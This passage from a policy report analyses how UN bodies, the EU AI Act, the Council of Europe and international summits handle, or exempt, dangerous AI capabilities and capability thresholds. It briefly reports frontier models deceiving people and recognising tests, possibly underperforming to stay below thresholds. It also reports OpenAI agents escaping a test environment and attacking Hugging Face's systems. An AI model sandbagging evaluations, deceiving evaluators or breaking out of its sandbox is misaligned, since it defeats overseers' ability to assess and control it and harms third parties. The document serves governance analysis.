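Six months later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader UN declaration called the Pact for the Future. The Compact committed them to a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue. The Pact deals with military AI separately, in its chapter on peace and security. In August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies by resolution 79/325, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and again confined both to the non-military domain.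 The Panel is to summarise existing research in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. It can therefore describe a dangerous capability and the evidence for it, but recommending the level at which states should act would probably exceed its mandate.

A "non-military" limit excludes less than a "national security" exemption. If a private individual uses a commercial model to make a biological weapon, neither the product nor the user is military, so the Panel can study the risk. Its first report covered dangers of this kind. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News article by Johnson, quotes the Panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", by itself or in the hands of malicious users. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the Dialogue that tests had shown frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested.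 A model that recognises a test could underperform and so score below a capability threshold.

The Panel's forty experts serve in their personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. This independence helps the Panel's credibility but does not give it access to unreleased models or classified results, so it depends on what developers and governments choose to publish for evidence on the newest capabilities.

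The first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the UN's record, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He did not propose any baseline himself.

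His concrete initiatives concerned other matters. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a child safety pledge for companies, a network of training centres, a fund for developing countries and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. The pledge is structured most like a threshold, because it asks companies to prove a system safe through testing and independent oversight before children can use it. But it applies to systems that children can reach, regardless of what those systems can do, and does not cover weapons. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

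Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", since the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He called for a ban on autonomous weapons, machines that select and attack targets without human control. Such a ban would not cover a general-purpose model in a defence ministry that can explain how to recover a virus, because that model does not select or attack targets.

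### One model, three uses

Suppose the company in the hypothetical case sells its model to the public across the EU. It licenses the same weights to the defence ministry of one EU country, which uses them to plan operations. The country's civilian intelligence agency tests a third copy, with the biological safeguards removed, to learn what an attacker could do with it. Suppose also that the country has ratified the Council of Europe convention and that the convention is in force.

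| Instrument | Sold to the public | Licensed to the defence ministry | Tested in the intelligence agency | Threshold that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Covered, by whatever measures the country has declared | Excluded | Excluded if the country chooses | None |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Ministry's use excluded; developer's duties for the model continue | Excluded | Compute threshold, for the developer only |
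| UN resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 | Covered, as advice and as a subject of study | Excluded | Unclear, because the agency is civilian | None |

Only the public version carries enforceable duties. Because its training exceeded the AI Act's compute threshold, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act itself does not specify how much uplift is unacceptable.

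Through those duties, the regulator also learns something about the ministry's copy, which has the same weights. Once the ministry trains its copy further, perhaps on classified research, the regulator can no longer rely on the public evaluation to assess it, and none of the three instruments entitles an outside body to test the new model.

The intelligence agency may withhold evidence that the developer and the regulator need. Suppose its testers discover that the model helps with a step that the developer's own trial missed. If they tell the developer, it has to consider the finding in its risk assessment, and the civilian rules begin to apply to it. Otherwise, the developer and the regulator continue to rely on the wrong result. The agency might have a good reason for secrecy, such as protecting a source, or it might want to use the capability itself. Neither the AI Act nor the UN resolutions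 require it to disclose the finding. The Council of Europe convention would require disclosure only if the country had chosen to apply the treaty to its intelligence work, and then only "as appropriate".

If the company instead supplied the model only to the ministry and the agency, the Council of Europe convention would exclude the ministry's copy and let the country exclude the agency's. The UN's civilian track would not cover the ministry's copy either. The AI Act would probably not apply, subject to the argument about systems and models. A developer that kept its most capable model for government customers would therefore face the fewest international duties for it.

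### Why governments want the exemptions, and what critics answer

Governments officially justify these exemptions on grounds of sovereignty. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and adds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, including systems that use lethal force. That is a fair description of the rules on targeting and prohibited weapons, but those rules set no capability level at which a ministry must test a general-purpose model or protect it from theft.

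Secrecy is a more practical reason for these exemptions. Article 14 of the Council of Europe convention requires governments to document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and to give people enough information to contest decisions based on those systems. An intelligence agency that gave its targets this information would reveal how it had found them. Test results are also sensitive, because they show a rival which abilities a state has and which ones worry it.

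The third reason is the need to get an agreement at all. Before the Council of Europe's negotiations began, an expert committee compared a detailed convention with a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state. Stoyanova records that the committee expected states to be more willing to bind themselves to the looser form. The committee was writing about the form of the treaty, but the same reasoning would favour a security exemption. Outsiders cannot check how much this reasoning influenced the exemptions, because the drafting group met in confidence and the public plenary documents do not reveal governments' positions. The United States signed the treaty, but two years later no state had ratified it, so the exemptions have not been enough to bring it into force.

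Exemptions also spread from one text to the next. According to Babická and Giacomin, the European Commission lobbied for the Convention to exclude systems developed only for national security and defence, so that it would match the AI Act. Negotiators of a future threshold agreement would start from these precedents.

Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, object that European law already has a better way to handle security. Several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights allow a government to limit a right for national security, but the limit must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, and a court can review it. Even in wartime, a state must follow a formal procedure to suspend some of its obligations. The same approach to AI would let a government keep a test secret or skip a safeguard if it could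 justify doing so, whereas an exemption requires no justification.

Other critics focus on technology that moves between military and civilian use. Besliu (2026) interviewed several of them in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, argued that checking a military system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the claim that military AI has no governance, arguing that procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. Both can be right, because a ministry may hold its suppliers to strict reliability standards and still never ask whether a stolen copy of a model would help someone make a virus.

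The critics' main point about thresholds is that a capability is the same whoever uses it. This is a strong argument for measuring every copy of a model in the same way and protecting every copy from theft, since weights stolen from a ministry are as useful to a thief as weights stolen from a company. It is a weaker argument for identical duties, because a rule that delays public release has no effect on a model that will never be released publicly. An agreement could apply one test to all models and attach different consequences to the results, but no existing instrument does so.

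The EU's national security exemption looks unlikely to change for now. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026) calls the outlook on national security "less promising" than on military AI, because the exemption is already in the EU AI Act.

Civilian rules may still affect armed forces indirectly. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns defence officials that exemptions have porous boundaries for dual-use technologies, and that civilian regulation can shape the market they buy from. If a civilian threshold led developers to build safeguards into every copy of a model, a defence ministry would have to accept them or negotiate their removal. Besliu describes such a dispute in the United States, where Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models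 for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

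## What the UN's security and disarmament bodies can decide

In its 1996 opinion on WHO, the International Court of Justice placed the regulation of armaments with the United Nations itself. Within the UN, it falls to the Security Council, which can bind every state, and the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations. The Council of Europe and the EU left security out, but neither UN body has to, because keeping international peace and security is the first purpose listed in the UN Charter.

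### Orders from the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures such as trade sanctions under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, which would include most rules for software companies, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

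The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the phrase broadly. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it applied the phrase to terrorism in general, and in resolution 1373 it ordered all states to make funding terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. These duties have no end date and are not aimed at any particular country. The same is true of the duties in resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

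The Council has set a numerical limit on a capability. In 1991, resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and to admit UN inspectors. The resolution had most of what a threshold needs: a defined capability, a numerical limit, an obligation and a way to check compliance. But the Council imposed it on a country that had just been defeated in Kuwait and had no veto.

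A permanent member can allow a threshold to pass without endorsing it, because an abstention does not count as a veto. For example, a draft resolution might require every state to impose the twofold-uplift rule from the hypothetical case on developers in its territory. If the United States votes against the draft, it fails even if the other fourteen members vote for it. If the United States and four others abstain and the remaining ten vote for it, it passes, and the United States must carry it out.

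The veto also applies to later changes, so any permanent member can block an attempt to loosen, tighten or repeal a rule that has no end date. A government that feared being stuck with an outdated biology test would probably insist on an expiry date, but then any permanent member could end the threshold by blocking its renewal.

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, including what goes on the Security Council's agenda. Nine members can therefore bring AI before the Council even if a permanent member objects, so it is much easier to hold a meeting than to agree on a rule.

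### Recommendations from the First Committee

The General Assembly handles disarmament and international security in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat. The Committee votes on draft resolutions each autumn and sends them to the full Assembly, which usually adopts them in December. Article 11 of the Charter lets the Assembly consider principles for disarmament and arms regulation and make recommendations about them to governments or the Security Council.

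The Assembly's most useful power here is to start treaty talks under rules that a majority chooses. In 2016 it voted to open negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons, over the objections of most nuclear-armed states. The following year 122 states adopted the treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A majority could open talks on AI capabilities the same way, but the states that have those capabilities might also refuse to join.

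A separate body, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, is the standing forum for negotiating arms treaties. It has 65 members and a strict consensus rule, and it last negotiated a treaty, the nuclear test ban, in 1996. India blocked the final text, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

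### The Council's first meetings on AI

The United Kingdom organised the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, wanted an expert discussion in specialised forums, which he said could take several years (The New Daily, 2023).

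The United States, under President Biden, convened the second meeting in December 2024. Two months earlier, the Council had adopted a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all fifteen members but creates no new legal duties. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, describes the statement in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) as a commitment to consider scientific advances more systematically. The statement dealt with science and technology in general and set no rule for AI.

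The American position had changed by the third meeting, which South Korea organised in September 2025. The US delegate said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. China called for a consensus on global AI governance. Poland's president argued that the Council could take the lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict, which would be very different from rules for commercial models.

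António Guterres came close to stating a capability threshold in his speech that day. He said AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). This standard concerns what a system helps people do, whoever owns it, and the model in the hypothetical case would breach it. But he was discussing how to regulate military uses, and "never" is not a level that anyone can test for. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so agreements on AI would need technology to verify them.

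Council members disagreed about the Council's role. According to Security Council Report, some thought the Council had to keep up with new technology to prevent threats, while others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia worried that the Council would pre-empt existing talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security on December 31, 2025, with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. The four governments were not speaking for the Council.

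### The meeting of September 23, 2026

As president of the Security Council in September 2026, France called a meeting on frontier AI during the General Assembly's busiest week. In that week's general debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The subject was urgent because in July AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

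The meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Earlier meetings had covered topics ranging from disinformation to peacekeeping. The Center on International Cooperation calls this meeting a ministerial-level briefing, which is normally a formal meeting of the Council, unlike "Arria-formula" meetings, which members host informally. The UN's press service covered it as SC/16462.

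France argued that the Council has authority because AI makes dual-use expertise more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. This matters for a shared threshold because it bases the Council's authority on what a model can teach, even if no army ever uses it. The ambassador of Liberia, an elected member, went further, saying that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Liberia's argument would cover almost any important technology, whereas France's points to specific, measurable abilities.

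The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting on AI. He said AI capabilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged governments to write common rules within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The other permanent members took these positions:

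- The United States opposed international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected rapid progress at the frontier as a reason to pause.
- China wanted international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers, according to The News International, and China called for public oversight of technology companies and more cooperation on open-source AI.
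- Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself. It wanted any dialogue to be between governments and to rest on consensus.
- The United Kingdom called for safety, transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents. Its foreign secretary argued that AI's benefits depend on having regulation in place.

The American and Russian positions both conflict with a binding threshold, for different reasons. China's position is more open but doesn't amount to support. A threshold that delayed the release of a model's weights would fit poorly with China's call for more open-source AI, and China could see an American-designed test as a form of the hegemony it was complaining about.

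The invited experts asked for more than any permanent member offered. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Bengio said that companies that describe themselves as trapped in a race, and say they would slow down if they could, are able to do so.

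Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

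Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Finally, he called for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter to global security.

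Amodei's proposed ban is a red line on use, and the weapon is already illegal under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The requests for common tests come closer to a capability threshold, but neither executive is reported to have proposed a value at which a duty should begin. Their support for common tests is worth something because their companies would be subject to the threshold, but this also gives them an interest in how demanding the tests are.

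Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked, disagreed with some of this emphasis. He thought the greatest danger was an imbalance in who has powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries or companies and everyone else. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do, and wanted wider use of open-source tools. His argument is a problem for a threshold that restricts release, because restriction could leave defenders with weaker models than the developers and governments that keep the strongest.

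Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no resolution or presidential statement, and Council briefings usually end without one.

### The open debate of November 24

The Council returned to AI two months later in a debate on conflict resolution and technological change. Guterres told members that they have "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated his July call for common baselines for frontier systems, but he looked to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which cover only non-military AI, to build cooperation.

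Again, press accounts describe speeches but no adopted text. The Council did gain an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on November 18, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). An informal group can study evidence and draft language, but it cannot make binding decisions.

Even non-binding language on technology is hard to agree on. On the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that Council members planned to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly because of new wording on technology.

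### Military AI in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has gone further than the Council in adopting texts on military AI. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on the subject, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted through the First Committee. According to Security Council Report, the resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and calls for responsible, human-centred use. It also asked Guterres to report on governments' views about the opportunities and risks of military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

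A separate series of resolutions concerns autonomous weapons. The full Assembly's votes on four of these First Committee texts were as follows:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, India |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, North Korea |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Russia, North Korea |
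| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia |

These texts won large majorities, with few votes against. But Russia opposed them every time, and the United States joined it in 2025 after voting for the earlier texts. Either country could veto such a text in the Security Council.

Governments that voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI would not necessarily accept a limit on commercial models. The four texts ask states to discuss, report and respect existing law, but none sets a capability level that a general-purpose model must not exceed without safeguards.

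### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only AI subject on which governments have spent years trying to draft possible legal rules within a UN disarmament framework. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Separate protocols cover specific weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus.

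In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. From 2023 its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. Guterres wanted a binding ban by the end of 2026, so the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November was the natural place to begin negotiating one.

Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The result fell well short of that, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate"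 in the final report.

Early on November 21, the parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the expert group will work on the text until 2028, and its recommendation will guide whether the text should be legally binding. The group also works by consensus, so a state that opposes a binding treaty can block that recommendation.

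The wording has advanced slightly, from "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument", but after ten years of expert talks the parties have not agreed to negotiate. Autonomous weapons should be easier to regulate than general-purpose models in at least one respect, because they are plainly weapons and nobody disputes that a disarmament body may discuss them. The talks are a discouraging precedent for agreeing on a numerical limit on AI in a forum where Russia and the United States can each block a decision.

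Supporters could leave the Convention and negotiate elsewhere by majority, as states did for landmines in the 1990s. They would probably get a stronger text sooner, but without the states whose weapons worry them most. Governments that wanted a capability threshold would face the same choice if they could not persuade the countries where the developers are.

### Summits on responsible military AI

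Governments have also met outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The summits produce political declarations rather than treaties.

About 60 governments endorsed the first summit's call to action, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed.

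The Seoul text came closer to addressing dangerous capabilities than most military AI agreements. It stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, by states or by terrorists. Defence and foreign ministries can therefore acknowledge the biological danger in a joint text if they are willing to. But the text did not define how much help from a model is too much, and it created no way to determine this.

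The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the first summit. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It deals with how armed forces develop and use AI systems, including how they test them and train operators, but sets no limit on what a model can do.

### UNIDIR's new centre

Unlike the Council and the summits, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has kept the support of all five permanent members for work on AI and security. In the summer of 2026 it set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The center is the UN's first permanent platform on the subject.

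The centre's work includes a new forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss military AI, and a project on misuse by armed groups, which already use AI to plan and carry out operations. The centre is also writing guidance for companies that design and develop military AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) presents this guidance as voluntary.

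All five governments can safely fund the centre because it cannot order them to do anything. For the same reason, Russian, Chinese and American experts could compare ways of testing a model there without committing their governments to the result. The work on armed groups offers the clearest opportunity for this, since it concerns what people outside governments can do with AI. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, acknowledged how unsettled the measurement is. He said AI is entering so many military functions that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

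### Whether the gap is legal or political

The UN's security and disarmament bodies may discuss security, but their negotiations on AI concern weapons and how armed forces use them. Negotiators typically ask whether a person chose the target or could have stopped the attack, a question that does not apply to a commercial model that answers questions about biology.

The obstacle to setting AI thresholds under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is largely legal. The treaty covers conventional weapons, which do not include a language model that explains virology. The separate 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to make biological weapons or help others make them, but it has no inspectorate and sets no limit on what software can do. The parties to the conventional weapons treaty could agree to expand its scope, but if they all wanted rules for general-purpose models,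 they could just as well write a new treaty.

The General Assembly has no comparable legal obstacle. Its own members chose to limit resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 to the "non-military domain". A majority could send a text on dangerous capabilities in both civilian and military models through the First Committee next autumn. The text would be a recommendation, even if it specified a test and a threshold level.

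The legal case for Security Council action is strong. If a natural Ebola outbreak can threaten the peace, so can a product that makes a deliberate outbreak much more likely. The Ebola epidemic was already killing people when the Council acted, while a model's score is only evidence of a possible danger, but resolutions 1373 and 1540 already impose general duties to prevent attacks that have not happened. France's argument about access to dual-use expertise fits that practice well.

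A more serious objection is that the Council was built to manage crises, and fifteen governments should not legislate for 193. States made the same complaint about resolution 1540. The objection has some force here because most countries would have no vote on a rule that affected which models their hospitals and universities could use. But it concerns legitimacy, and the Council could still adopt a resolution with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. No court routinely reviews the Council's decisions about what threatens the peace.

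The obstacle in the Security Council is political. Lawyers can often work around a badly drafted mandate, but not a veto. The United States opposes global governance of AI, Russia wants national control, and China would have to accept tests that apply to its own laboratories.

A disaster could change those positions quickly. The Council adopted resolution 1373 17 days after the September 11 attacks. If an AI-assisted attack led to similar agreement, the Council could impose safeguards on every developer within weeks. It would not have time to develop the test and the threshold value itself, so it would have to take them from someone else.

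## What smaller groups of states, and the United States and China, have agreed

If the Security Council ever needed a test and a threshold value quickly, the obvious source would be a smaller group of governments that had already worked them out. One group promised to try to do so in Seoul in May 2024, at the second of a series of international AI summits that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

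### The Seoul promise

On May 22, 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They recognised that governments should work with companies, researchers and civil society to "identify thresholds" at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

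The ministers also described AI systems that could "meaningfully assist" people outside governments in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. These abilities are similar to those in the hypothetical case, and no other joint text by so many governments comes as close to a shared capability threshold.

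The ministers had still only agreed on a plan to find thresholds, in a non-binding political declaration. They did not choose a test or a value, or name a body to propose them. The word "meaningfully" also leaves open whether doubling a novice's chance of success would count.

The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, although it had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of AI risks in general terms. Russia and Brazil did not sign either, though Brazil had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

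A day before the ministers' statement, sixteen companies agreed to the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

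Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so the thresholds may differ between companies. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories. None came from the three Chinese companies among the twenty signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

### What became of it in Paris and New Delhi

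The ministers' side of the agreement lost momentum faster than the companies' side. In the summer of 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI. But governments had no agreed thresholds to present when they met in Paris in February 2025.

France had broadened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories said of the Seoul promises only that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said it had not signed because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the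 harder questions of national security.

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, again endorsed the same declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. They were among nearly 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed it. The declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Companies at the summit made new commitments to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing across languages. Neither governments nor companies adopted the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted.

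This is partly because the Biden administration left office eight months after signing the Seoul statement, before the deadline for proposals. It is also because each host writes a new agenda, and the summits have no permanent secretariat to remind governments what they promised at the last one.

### The G7's code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada) began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October, the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions for companies, including testing their models before and after release, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights from theft.

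The code's list of risks to examine includes many of those in the Seoul statement, such as lower barriers to making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. A developer that followed the code would run something like the virology trial in the hypothetical case. But the code would not help the developer decide how to respond to the result, because the G7 did not tie any of the eleven actions to a level of ability.

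In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions, such as how they define and classify risks, how they test for them and who inside the company is responsible. The OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in the first group to report.

The OECD's scheme has no threshold either, and nobody checks the answers against the models. It is useful for setting a shared threshold because it presents companies' own methods in one format. Negotiators could see where several companies already set similar thresholds, which would be easier than starting from nothing. Chinese developers would be missing from the comparison, since China is not in the G7 or the OECD.

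### Two coalitions in the autumn of 2026

New groups formed quickly after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. On September 21, as the General Assembly was gathering, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Their appeal appears to be the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* attributes to Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre.

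France did not sign. Seven weeks later, on November 9, President Emmanuel Macron gathered around 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, AI company leaders and researchers. They backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, because frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects.

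Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak. The criticism is fair with respect to thresholds, because press accounts of the Call mention no level of capability at which a company would have to shut a model down.

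By November 23, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. Macron then argued that agreement to its principles should be a condition for market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A company could refuse to sign a voluntary text without penalty, but losing customers in 18 countries would be expensive. The principles would first have to become much more specific, because a customs officer or regulator cannot reject a product for failing to meet a principle as broad as "accountability".

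The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of major economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). One advantage of the G20 over the September and November coalitions is that it includes both the United States and China.

### Bridgetown and the smaller states

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and have had little say in these agreements. Partly for their benefit, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on November 23, 2026. It aimed to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society.

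The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. Participants also wanted every country to have a basic level of computing power, supplied through regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models. According to Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, they urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

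UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", and Xinhua reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica, his outline includes common approaches to testing, clear safeguards, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. A capability threshold would fit naturally into this outline by specifying which test results require safeguards. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to press for the framework.

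Mottley was more specific about what a small state needs. According to allAfrica, she agreed that a frontier company should have to pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the company's models with a "kill switch" in an emergency. She said the buyer's ability to end the arrangement "has to be a condition of the sale".

These demands differ from a threshold in who decides. With Mottley's switch, the customer's government acts when it sees danger, without waiting for a foreign laboratory to report a score. That would help against an agent attacking the bank through a company's servers, but not against a model whose weights anyone could download, or an outbreak that someone in another country had started with a model's help. A small state would probably want both the switch and a threshold.

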